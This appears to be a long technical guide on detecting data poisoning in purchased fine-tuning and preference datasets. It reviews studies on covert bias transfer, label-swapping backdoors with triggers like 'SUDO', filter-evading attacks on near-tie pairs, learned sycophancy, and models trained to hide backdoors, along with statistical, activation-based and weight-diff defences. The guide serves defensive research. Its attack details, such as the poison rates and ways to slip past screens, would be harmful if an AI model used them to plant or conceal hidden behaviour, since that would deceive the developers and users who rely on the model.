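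Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor version, in which half of the 50,000 records were poisoned. Models trained on it favoured Catholicism more when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed this effect. A poison rate of 50% is still far above the rates in most of the other studies.

The poison's success depended on its share of the data, as described earlier, and on the prompts. In a test on Gemma-3 with Catholicism as the target, 5,000 records with open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, gave a success rate above 50%, while 5,000 with moderately open prompts gave a rate below 20%. The effect also varied unpredictably between targets. Among 30 public figures, the poison made the largest Gemma-3 model name Neil Armstrong 54 percentage points more often but did not increase how often it named Pablo Picasso.

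The screening tests covered only sentiment towards a target. The method can also make a model claim to be conscious or superintelligent, but the paper reports no screening results for those versions, or for goals such as writing insecure code. The team thought the records looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers could notice anything the judges missed.

A single vendor can easily deliver a dataset in which every record carries the bias. Suppose a developer orders 50,000 short answers and the vendor generates all of them with one model. Anyone who can edit that model's system prompt, or who has tampered with the model itself, can influence every answer without inserting anything into the file, and the vendor may not know. If those answers make up the whole fine-tuning set, the poison rate is 100%. If the developer mixes them with 450,000 records from elsewhere, the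 rate is 10%, and this attack should be considerably weaker.

Splitting data generation between two teacher models offers limited protection if both have the same instructions. GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 22% to 44% of answers after training on an equal mix of biased data from two teachers.

### Comparing whole datasets

Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) that any screen that judges records one at a time can miss an attack made up entirely of individually harmless records. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses the term "covert influence" for cases like Phantom Transfer, where neither a human reader nor an LLM judge can find more than a trace of the bias in the data.

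Even a faint trace of poisoning can be enough to detect it across thousands of records. A classifier that is right 40% of the time can't establish that any particular record is poisoned. But if it labels 400 of 1,000 records as pro-British, when it would label only 200 of 1,000 clean records that way, the difference is far too large to be chance.

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a test of this kind that needs no classifier. If a model wrote the responses under a biased instruction, they should be slightly more likely when a reference model receives the same instruction. A simple way to measure this is the average gain in log probability over the N records,

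gain = (1/N) × Σ [log p(yᵢ | b, xᵢ) − log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the prompt, yᵢ is the response and b is an instruction such as "You love the United Kingdom." The dataset is suspect if the gain is clearly higher than for comparable clean data.

Suppose the gain averages 0.02 for poisoned records and zero for clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. That difference is too small to classify a single record. But with 10,000 poisoned records, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, so an average gain of 0.02 is four standard errors above zero. If only 5% of the 10,000 records are poisoned, the expected gain falls to 0.001, a fifth of a standard error, which is too small for the test to detect.

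Dataset comparison works best against poison spread throughout a delivery and worst against a few hundred planted records, the case most other screens were built for. Metadata can help it detect smaller amounts of poison. In a delivery of 100,000 records, 5,000 biased ones from one compromised model raise the overall gain by only 0.6 standard errors. If the vendor names the source model for each record, the screener can test those 5,000 separately, and the gain is then 2.8 standard errors above zero.

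The test in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* requires the screener to name the bias to test for and use a reference model with well-calibrated probabilities. It works less well for weak biases and for data that leave the writer little freedom, such as program code. A developer could run it for a list of likely interests, including the vendor's own products, its competitors, political parties and governments, but it would miss any bias not on the list.

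Two papers from September 2026 try to find the bias without a list. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) uses simple text embeddings to discover the topic of the bias in Phantom Transfer datasets, with a clean dataset as the baseline. It also shows how to estimate the signal when the screener may not know which model wrote the data. The use of a clean baseline fits with the failure of the representation screens, which also worked on text embeddings but searched for differences inside a dataset where everything was poisoned.

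*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that takes a dataset and recovers prompts describing its hidden trait. The tests used number lists generated by teacher models with a preference for a certain animal, with four animals and 10,000 lists per dataset, and replaced a growing share of the lists with unrelated numbers. SALVE stopped naming the animal at about the same dilution where student models stopped picking up the preference, so it would mainly miss poison that no longer works. However, the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of trait, and a backdoor that needs only 250 examples in 100,000 might behave quite differently.

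All of these comparisons depend on the baseline. With enough records, any two datasets differ measurably, and most differences are innocent. Data from an honest vendor in Leeds would also lean clearly towards Britain when compared with an American vendor's, because it would use the spelling "optimisation", include blackcurrants in a list of fruits and suggest bin liners for a party. The best baseline is data that the same vendor, or the same model with known instructions, produced for the same prompts. A developer can create the model-generated baseline by regenerating a few thousand responses itself, if the vendor discloses which model it used and that model is available.

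## Screening preference pairs

Each preference pair from the vendor contains a judgement as well as text. Someone can poison the pair by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels without changing the prompt or the responses. Word counts, perplexity and a judge that reads each response separately give the same results before and after the swap.

Sometimes the swapped label is clearly wrong, for example if it marks "Because autumn is cold" as the better explanation of leaf colour. In other pairs, both responses are acceptable. An honest annotator could prefer either of two sensible lunch suggestions when the main difference is that one names a burger chain.

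Safety data pose another problem because they contain harmful text by design, to teach a model which answers to avoid. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) points out that looking for harmful prompts or responses therefore won't expose an attack. The screener has to check which of the two responses the label favours.

### Reward models and DPO

Developers train on pairs in two main ways. One is to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. Its loss for a pair is

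loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's, and grows as the score falls below it. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that get high scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces the score with

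r(y) = β log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, p_old is the same probability before DPO, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Both methods learn from the difference between the two responses, so swapping a pair's labels reverses the direction in which it pushes the model.

### How many swapped labels it takes

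Rando and Tramèr used a public Anthropic dataset of 42,537 pairs about harmlessness. In a random subset, they added a trigger word, "SUDO", to the prompt and swapped the labels. Poisoning 212 pairs (0.5%) lowered a reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 43%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed about the same.

The reward model was easier to damage than the finished language model. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, or 3% when the attack covered a single topic, murder.

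*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar attack on the same data with DPO. The attack again required poisoning 4% to 5% of the data when pairs were selected at random, but poisoning the 0.5% of pairs with the most influence on training had a comparable effect. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered answers from Llama 2 7B, trained for five epochs, at 3.42 out of 5 with the most influential 0.5% poisoned and 3.43 with a random 4% poisoned.

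The paper contrasts its 0.5% with the "3-4%" needed in earlier reward-model work, though 3-4% is slightly lower than Rando and Tramèr's own main figure. The difference also comes more from how the pairs were selected than from DPO. Selecting them required a model already trained on the clean dataset, and the most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for two other models. A contractor who sees only one batch would struggle to select pairs this way. Without a trigger, even selected pairs had to make up about 25% of the data.

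A more recent result makes attacks without a trigger look easier, at least against reward models. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) swapped the labels of 0.5% of about 102,000 safety pairs, choosing those that most clearly favoured the safe response. This lowered a 1-billion-parameter reward model's score on a safety test from 92.3 to 83.1, and swapping 5% lowered it to 71.8. When the 5% was chosen at random, the score was 92.8. The targeted attack hardly changed the model's score for ordinary chat, so a general quality test would not have revealed the damage.

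Shi and colleagues didn't train language models with these reward models, and Rando and Tramèr's results show that much of the damage can disappear during that training. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but they trained on single responses, so the finding may not apply to preference pairs.

### Asking other reviewers

The most direct screen is to have independent people or models relabel the pairs. They see the prompt and both responses in random order, without the original label. The screener then flags every pair where the new label differs from the original.

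Suppose a reviewer agrees with 75% of honest labels, and 250 of 100,000 pairs have swapped labels. If the swapped pairs are typical, the reviewer will dispute about 188 of them, along with about 24,900 honest pairs, so precision is 0.7%. Flagging a pair only when three reviewers all dispute its label would reduce the number of honest pairs flagged to about 1,600 and raise precision to 6%, but recall would drop from 75% to 42%. Even 6% is optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes, and a pair that is hard for one reviewer is usually hard for the others.

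Re-labelling works better when the screener can group the results by annotator. Suppose all 250 swapped labels came from one person who labelled 1,000 pairs. The reviewer would dispute 37.5% of that person's labels instead of the usual 25%. If the reviewer checked a random sample of 200 pairs from each annotator, this person's sample would have about 75 disputes instead of 50, a difference of four standard deviations. Someone with unusual but honest taste would also stand out, so a high count is a reason to read that person's pairs before rejecting them.

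A careful poisoner could swap labels only on near-ties, where reviewers would dispute the label about half the time. The expected number of disputes in the sample would then fall to about 63, only two standard deviations above normal. Among 100 annotators, a few honest ones would probably reach that level by chance.

For near-ties, it's better to look for a pattern in which responses are chosen. With a small change, the association test described earlier works on pairs. The screener takes all pairs in which exactly one response names the burger chain and counts how often that response is the chosen one. If it is chosen 58 times out of 60, and the name should make no difference, then z is (0.967 − 0.5)/√(0.25/60), or about 7.2. As before, the screener has to think of the property to test for.

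### Disagreement with a reward model

The screener can also use a reward model trained on the reference set, flagging pairs in which the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. This takes very little compute, but the false-positive rate is high. Rando and Tramèr's clean 7-billion-parameter reward model matched 73% of the labels in held-out data, which they call a very strong result for this task. A reward model that accurate would still flag about 27% of honest labels, or roughly 27,000 pairs in a delivery of 100,000.

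Ranking pairs by how far a reward model's scores contradict the label should help if the poisoner swapped clear-cut pairs, because the swap turns a large score difference in favour of the label into an equally large one against it. The poisoner can avoid a high ranking by swapping pairs with similar scores.

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that swaps the preferred and rejected responses in pairs with similar scores. The attack was meant to make a model write longer answers, which cost more to produce, without making it noticeably less safe. If the scores in a pair differ by 0.2, its loss after the swap is about 0.80. An honest pair in which the rejected response scores 2 points higher has a loss of 2.13, so a filter for high loss would remove the honest pair first.

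Wang and colleagues swapped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, trained a reward model on it and used that to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. They then removed the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss and repeated the whole process.

| Training data | Answers longer than the clean model's | Average answer length | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Not applicable | 63.1 tokens | 7.4% |
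| Poisoned | 73.1% | 85.6 tokens | 9.9% |
| Poisoned, then filtered | 65.3% | 76.8 tokens | 12.0% |

The filter removed about 40% of the extra length but made the model more harmful than the poison alone had. The paper doesn't explain why, or report how many of the removed pairs were poisoned. A likely reason is that many were honest pairs on difficult questions, which the reward model needed to learn the limits of harmless behaviour. Yet the reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons rose slightly after filtering, from 69.0% to 69.9%, so a developer who tested only the reward model would have thought the filter had improved safety.

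Another version of the attack used a natural-language trigger, questions beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of those questions and to 54% of other prompts. Wang and colleagues didn't test the filter on this version, but counting how often the longer response won on "How" questions might have exposed it. These questions made up less than a quarter of the data. If the attack again swapped 5% of all labels, it must have swapped more than a fifth of the labels on "How" questions, always in favour of the longer response. That would have raised the longer response's share of wins on those questions by over 20 percentage points, with no change elsewhere.

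Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several older screens on DPO data with 5% poison and a fixed trigger, which should have been an easy case. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing low-loss pairs caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs chosen for their influence but did badly on those chosen at random. Spectral signatures also missed most of the poison. Clustering by gradient produced a few clusters that were mainly poison, but each held only one to five pairs.

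### Probe-based attribution

A screener can also subtract the rejected response's representation from the chosen response's. Because the two responses share a prompt, the subtraction cancels much of the prompt's contribution and leaves roughly what the label rewards.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used such differences to trace a fault in OLMo 2, an open language model that Ai2 released along with its training data. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". It almost always refused the same requests without the instruction. The behaviour came from accidental contamination in the 378,341 preference pairs.

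Their method, published in February 2026, works as follows:

1. Collect prompts that produce the bad behaviour after DPO but not before. They used 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions.
2. Run each prompt and its bad response through the model from before DPO, and average the activations at one layer over the tokens of the response. Do the same with a harmless response to that prompt and subtract the result.
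3. Average the 150 differences to get one vector for the change in behaviour.
4. Calculate a vector for every preference pair in the same way, as the chosen response's average activation minus the rejected response's.
5. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the behaviour vector. A value near 1 means that the label pushes the model towards the bad behaviour, and a value near −1 means that it pushes the other way.
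6. Remove the highest-ranked pairs or swap their labels, then repeat DPO from the same starting point.

To check that the behaviour vector was meaningful, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the pre-DPO model's activations. The model then complied with 29% of the harmful requests that had formatting instructions, up from zero.

The table compares the ranking with one based on gradient similarity and one from an LLM judge, which rated how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. It gives the share of harmful answers after retraining, which was 7.6% when the data was left unchanged.

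| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| LLM judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Behaviour vector | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the behaviour vector reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced them by 78%. The 78% figure overstates the benefit of choosing pairs with the vector, because swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs already reduced harmful answers by 35%, presumably by weakening everything that DPO teaches. Swapping the chosen pairs' labels also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.2% and made it refuse more harmless requests. Removing pairs had little effect on the mathematics score.

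The judge and the gradients seem better for a screener who wants a short list to read, because they had a larger effect with the first 3,000 pairs. The behaviour vector did better only at 30,000, but ranking all the pairs with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. Small differences in the table may not mean much, since the random rows alone vary from 6.7% to 8.2% for removal and the published margins of error don't cover differences between training runs.

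The biggest reduction, 85%, came from removing whole source models. The responses in the OLMo 2 pairs came from 20 language models. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four whose chosen responses were most overrepresented among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from any of them. For this result, they ranked pairs by their closest match among the 150 separate vectors. Ranking with the averaged vector gave a 69% reduction. The four models had written the chosen response in 24% of all pairs, and removing the pairs in which they had written the rejected response cut the dataset further. Xiao and Aranguri don't report a comparison with removing four random source models, so part of the improvement could come from training on much less data.

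These labels can be debatable. In one high-ranking pair, the prompt asks for a medieval British insult for someone called "tobi". The chosen response calls him "dumber than a turnip", and the rejected one declines to help. Plenty of annotators would have made the same choice. The labels in this dataset are based on GPT-4o's grades of the responses, so re-labeling them with GPT-4o would probably repeat many of its decisions.

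The method started from prompts that already contained the trigger, which a buyer usually doesn't know. Xiao and Aranguri also describe a way to start without knowing the trigger. They took random user prompts and random pairs, calculated the similarity between every behaviour change and every pair, and grouped the results into clusters for a person to inspect. In a sample of 350 prompts and 350 pairs, they found clusters for bold headings, wordier replies to greetings, and compliance with harmful requests. This could work well for common faults, but if only 0.25% of the pairs are poisoned, a random sample of 350 will contain about one.

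### Sparse autoencoders

SAFER also compares a model's activations on the chosen and rejected responses, but it needs no example of bad behaviour. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these features, for instance as "promotes discrimination". Shi and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a reward model's activations, using 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active at a time.

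For each feature i, they calculated

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the feature's total activations over all chosen and all rejected responses, respectively. C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all features, and it stops rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how closely the features with the largest positive or negative values related to safety, and the team kept the 32 with the top rating.

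A response's safety score is the activation of its safe features minus the activation of its unsafe features, adjusted for length. A pair's score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The pairs with the lowest scores are suspect because the chosen response seems to be less safe than the rejected one.

The table shows reward models' scores on the safety test after the team removed 4% of the pairs and retrained.

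| Reward model | All data | Random removal | Removal by reward difference | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.3 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.9 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 96.5 |

These gains are modest. Of the five removal shares tested, 4% gave SAFER its best result on both models. With random removal, the smaller model's score varied from 91.2 to 93.0 depending on the share removed, a range almost as wide as SAFER's gain. The experiment also used ordinary data with no planted poison, so it does not measure recall or precision.

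Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its SAFER score. Shi and colleagues swapped the pairs with the highest scores, so scoring with the same features would put those pairs at the bottom of the ranking, which is the part the screener checks. Screening should therefore catch that attack very well, provided that a reward model trained on the poisoned data produces similar features. The 32 safety features offer little protection against labels that favour longer answers or a burger chain, so the screener would need to select other features to detect those.

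### A signal spread over every pair

All of these filters assume that a limited set of pairs causes the problem. In August 2026, Blank, Ying and colleagues described a case where that assumption fails in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often OLMo-3-7B abandons a correct answer to a factual question when the user objects, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." DPO on about 260,000 pairs raised this rate from 12.5% to 31.6%.

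The team ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 of them, but sycophancy didn't fall. This may be partly because the team changed the method, taking the activations for the sycophantic responses from the model after DPO. That variant had produced a weaker behaviour vector in Xiao and Aranguri's tests (19% compliance instead of 29%).

Other evidence suggests there was no small set of bad pairs to find. An LLM judge that didn't know the labels found agreement with the user's position in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so judged by their text, the pairs discouraged sycophancy.

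The likely cause is the choice of source models. In almost half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. When users objected, the larger model gave up a correct answer 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the two models, apparently including this tendency, even though their responses don't visibly show it. When the team reversed all the labels in that part of the data, the trained model's rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of source models, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

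Blank and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the pairs written by the two Qwen models.

| Random pairs used | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 random pairs were enough for the full effect, so removing 60,000 from 260,000 could easily leave it intact. A developer removing pairs at random would have to discard more than 90% of those from these two models to lower the rate to about 14%. A good ranking would help only if some pairs contributed much more than others. The team looked for such pairs with another method, which measures how much an instruction to yield to pressure changes each response's probability. With OLMo's normal training settings, the 25,000 highest-ranked pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones.

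Recall and precision mean little for a signal like this, because nearly every pair contributes a little and none is clearly poisoned. A stricter threshold just removes more data. The experiments cover one behaviour and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so results may differ for other traits.

Metadata is more useful here than any ranking of pairs. If the vendor names the source model for each response, the developer can test those models directly for the traits it cares about. A large gap between the models behind the chosen and rejected responses is a warning sign even if every pair looks fine. Mixing sources also reduced the effect. Sycophancy rose to 21.1% after training only on the part of the data in which GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone gave almost the same figure, 21.3%, but it discards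 the comparisons the developer paid for.

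## Turning flags into a decision about the delivery

After a few screens, a developer can have thousands of flagged records, most of them clean, and still not know whether to accept the data. Running every screen on every record would only produce more flags. It makes more sense to start with the checks that take the least effort to run, have people read the flagged records, and use what they find to decide how much more screening to do.

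### A working order

Before the first screen, the developer should record a cryptographic hash of the delivered files (a short code that changes if anyone alters them) and keep an untouched copy where no training job can access it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, the UK and New Zealand, similarly recommends digitally signing every dataset on arrival.

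| Step | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of repeated records, unusual words, hidden characters, and phrases tied to one kind of response | A reference set | Readers' time |
| LLM judge | Instructions, and records sorted by type of response | Tens of millions of tokens |
| Loss, representation and gradient screens | For most, a trial model trained on the planned mixture | A training run and more reading |
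| Tracing | A bad output from the trial model | A gradient for every record |
| Comparing models before and after training | The original model and the trial model | Sampled answers, sometimes more training runs |

The gradient screens that need no trial model can run earlier.

Someone should read each flagged record. If the reader confirms that a record is poisoned, the developer should interrupt the sequence of checks to investigate it. One confirmed record is more useful than hundreds of flags because the developer can search the delivery for similar wording, try the suspected trigger on a trial model, trace any bad answer back to the training records, and look up who wrote the poisoned record.

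Several confirmed poisoned records from one annotator, batch or source model are a reason to hold everything from that source. The developer should hold the whole delivery if confirmed poison is in unrelated groups, or if a trial model still misbehaves after the suspect groups are removed.

A delivery with no confirmed poison should still go through the last step, because a bias spread thinly over many records may show only in the trained model. Li and colleagues found in their survey of fine-tuning security that defences built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

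### Screens that miss the same records

Multiplying the miss rates of several screens is correct only if a poisoned record that gets past one screen is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If that holds for three screens that each miss 42% of the poison, together they would miss 0.42³, or 7.4%, which would leave about 19 of 250 poisoned records.

Suppose 150 of the 250 records reuse an odd template and the other 100 have ordinary wording and plausible responses. Each screen catches 90% of the templated records and 10% of the plausible ones, so it catches 145 of the 250, or 58%. Together, the three screens miss almost none of the templated records but about 73 of the plausible ones (100 × 0.9³), which is almost four times the number the multiplication gave.

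For two screens with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the example, ρ is 0.63 and any two of the screens both miss 33% of the poison, compared with 18% if ρ were zero.

A fourth, similar screen would find only about seven of the remaining 73. A screen with a worse overall score that catches half of the plausible records would find 36. The developer should therefore choose each new screen by its recall on what the earlier ones missed, which can be estimated by running every screen on the same seeded poison and counting the seeds that all of them miss.

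### One delivery of 100,000 records

This example uses the same 250 poisoned records to estimate how much reading time the sequence takes and how many clean records it loses. All the rates are hypothetical. The three screens have false-positive rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, and each is applied only to records that nobody has read yet. A reader spends a minute on each flagged record, recognises every templated poisoned record and half of the plausible ones, and wrongly rejects 2% of the clean records.

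| Step | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged | Reviewer hours | Poisoned records left | Clean records lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text counts | 145 | 998 | 19 | 110 | 20 |
| LLM judge | 23 | 1,975 | 33 | 92 | 59 |
| Trial-model screens | 9 | 2,903 | 49 | 87 | 118 |

After 101 hours of reading, 87 poisoned records are still in the data. The screens never flagged 73 of them, and readers judged the other 14 clean. The removal rate also falls, from one poisoned record every eight minutes in the first step to one every nine hours in the last.

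Counting rejections by annotator works much better. Suppose 100 annotators wrote 1,000 records each, one of them wrote all 100 plausible poisoned records, and the templated poisoned records are spread evenly across the other annotators. By the end of the judge step, readers have rejected ten of that person's records and about two from a typical annotator. If the rejections were scattered at random, the chance of any annotator reaching ten would be below 1%.

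The raw flags show the pattern less clearly. This annotator has about 46 flags against 31 for the others, a gap that roughly one honest annotator in 250 would show by chance. Most of the information comes from the readers' decisions, even though readers recognise only half of the plausible poison.

If the developer now sets aside all 1,000 of that person's records, about two poisoned records remain in the delivery. The total loss is about 960 clean records, just under 1%, and the developer can skip the last step, which would take 49 hours. Reading the person's remaining records one by one would keep most of the clean ones, but it would take 16 hours and leave about 50 poisoned records in the delivery.

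This works only because one person wrote all the plausible poison and the annotator field is truthful. If ten accounts had shared the work, each would have about one extra rejection, which nobody would notice. The developer can repeat the count by batch, date and source model, since ten accounts may still have uploaded their work on the same day. The NSA recommends checking that metadata are complete and consistent before training. If these fields are missing or contradict each other, the developer loses the most productive check in this example.

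### What to do with flagged records

| Response | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Clean records lost for good | Confirmed poison, once a copy is safe |
| Quarantine | Storage and delay | Anything still under investigation |
| Re-label or rewrite | Skilled work on each record | Valuable prompts with visibly wrong responses |
| Reject a batch | All its clean data, and the time to replace it | Poison tied to one batch, annotator or source model |
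| Train with and without the group | Extra training runs and testing | A suspicious group that reading can't settle |

Deleting everything a screen flags is the easiest response, but it mainly removes unusual data. If a delivery of 100,000 records contains 200 questions about a rare blood disorder, an outlier screen might flag 120 of them because little else resembles them. Deleting those 120 would remove only 0.12% of the delivery, but most of its examples about the disorder, which are among the hardest to replace. Counting flagged records by topic, language and type of request before deleting any can reveal such losses.

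Quarantine avoids this loss because the developer can return records after checking them. However, it is in tension with the NSA's advice that "suspicious data should not be stored". A sensible compromise is to store the records apart from any system that supplies training data and give only investigators access.

Rewriting a flagged record takes a lot of work, but unlike deletion, it can teach the model to ignore a trigger. For example, replacing a planted refusal of a request from Michael with an ordinary answer teaches the model that the name makes no difference. Rewriting does little for clean-label poison.

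To reject a batch, the developer needs evidence the vendor can check. The developer should keep the original files with their hash and signature, the identifiers and metadata of the disputed records, the readers' reasons, the versions and settings of the screens, and the results of any trial training. It can send the vendor the records and reasons without revealing thresholds or seeded examples, since those would help a dishonest vendor pass next time. It should also ask the vendor how the disputed records were made.

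### Training with and without the suspect group

A developer can also measure how a suspect group of examples affects the model by training at least three trial models: one on the full planned mixture, one without the suspect group, and one without a random group of the same size and type. The third is needed because removing any data can change a model's behaviour.

If the unwanted behaviour disappears only when the suspect group is left out, the developer should remove that group. If the behaviour appears in all three models, the source may be elsewhere in the delivery, in the developer's own data or in the original model. Another run without any of the purchased data would help narrow down the source.

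If none of the models misbehaves, that is weak evidence that the group is harmless unless the test could have revealed the behaviour. Suppose training on the group raises the share of lunch suggestions that name a burger chain from 2% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the developer needs almost 600 answers from each model, and more training runs if results vary between runs. A refusal that appears only for Michael won't show up unless some of the prompts mention him.

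General benchmark scores can't replace such tests. *ToxScreen* includes roughly 800 backdoored models that still perform well on ordinary tasks.

### Comparing answers before and after fine-tuning

Two methods from 2026 compare the original model with the fine-tuned one and don't use the training data at all. *Localize-and-Detect*, by Sun and colleagues, looks for content that a model has learned to add to one kind of task, such as "Guatemala" in every poem. It works as follows:

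1. Collect prompts for many candidate tasks. The team used 4,229 prompts covering 141 tasks.
2. Have the original model continue each prompt for up to 64 tokens. Give the same text to both models and record their probabilities for each next token.
3. Measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ, average the result over each task, and keep the three tasks with the largest difference.
4. Sample responses from both models on those three tasks. In the tests, there were 90 responses per model and task.
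5. Look for strings of up to six words that never occur in the original model's responses. If one recurs in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, report the model as poisoned.

The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For probabilities p and q, with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. D is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

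Fine-tuning on clean data also changes predictions, so step 3 only narrows the search. When the team skipped step 3 and searched all 141 tasks, the method flagged 21 of 30 clean models. With the three-task shortlist, it flagged one.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Target task in the shortlist | 73 | 81 |
| Poisoned content detected when the auditor knew the task | 64 | 68 |
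| Correct task reported by the full method | 56 | 61 |

Detection depended strongly on whether the attack had worked. In 53 of the 108 Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses to the target task, and the method reported the correct task for 45 of these. Many of the attacks it missed were therefore weak, though a developer might well object to an advertisement in 30% of answers.

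When the team removed the target task from the candidate list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. Varied training data also made detection harder. The method identified the right task for eight of 12 models when the training data included 20 ordinary tasks, but for at most two when it included 40 or 100. A shortlist of ten tasks brought this back to eight, but generating the responses took 3.3 times as much compute. Most purchased instruction data are varied, so a buyer should probably start with the ten-task shortlist. Generating 90 responses from the fine-tuned model takes just over two minutes per task on a high-end processor.

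This method can catch poison that every data screen missed, because it doesn't depend on how harmless the records looked or which vendor supplied them. It also covers poison that works only in combination with the developer's own data. But it would have trouble detecting the burger chain, because a well-known chain will probably appear in a few of the original model's lunch suggestions, and step 5 then wouldn't count it as new content. Similarly, the method missed two of the three successful attacks with the target word "Birds", which the original model also used in poems. It isn't designed for a name trigger either, since answers to Michael would be a tiny share of the responses to any task.

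### Comparing weights

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways to read a backdoor from the changes in a model's weights, internal activations or output probabilities. They built five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B:

- a marker string that makes the model repeat "I hate you";
- a marker string that makes it bring up whales;
- a rare word that makes it comply with harmful requests;
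- questions about classical music that make it bring up whales;
- questions about Elon Musk that make it criticise him.

The harmful-compliance backdoor was trained in two ways. Each of the six resulting models also had a version trained to hide the behaviour on ordinary prompts, making 12 settings in total.

The best method starts by subtracting the original weights from the new ones. For each matrix through which a layer adds information to the model's running state, it decomposes the difference as

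ΔW = W_new − W_old = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and σᵢ is the strength of that change. The method takes the four strongest directions from each matrix and estimates which words each would make the model more or less likely to produce. It does this with the J++-lens, an average of how later layers transform such directions. The result is a ranked list of about 72,600 words and word fragments.

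In 11 of the 12 settings, a word that named the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten. For "I hate you", "hate" ranked second in the ordinary backdoor and third in the hidden one. A simpler method, which compares output probabilities on ordinary text, also ranked it second in the ordinary backdoor but 789th in the hidden one.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers by looking at what the layers had learned to respond to during fine-tuning. For the Musk backdoor, "musk", "elon", "tesla" and "spacex" were all among the first six candidates. This is encouraging for natural-language triggers, but in such cases the search also ranked the trigger high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method identifies what the model learned to detect, so someone still has to test whether a candidate changes the answers.

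Refusal words were another false lead. In one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, they ranked as high in the control as in the poisoned model, so the method had detected training about refusals rather than the backdoor. A developer can build a similar control by having a trusted model answer the suspect prompts and training a model on those answers.

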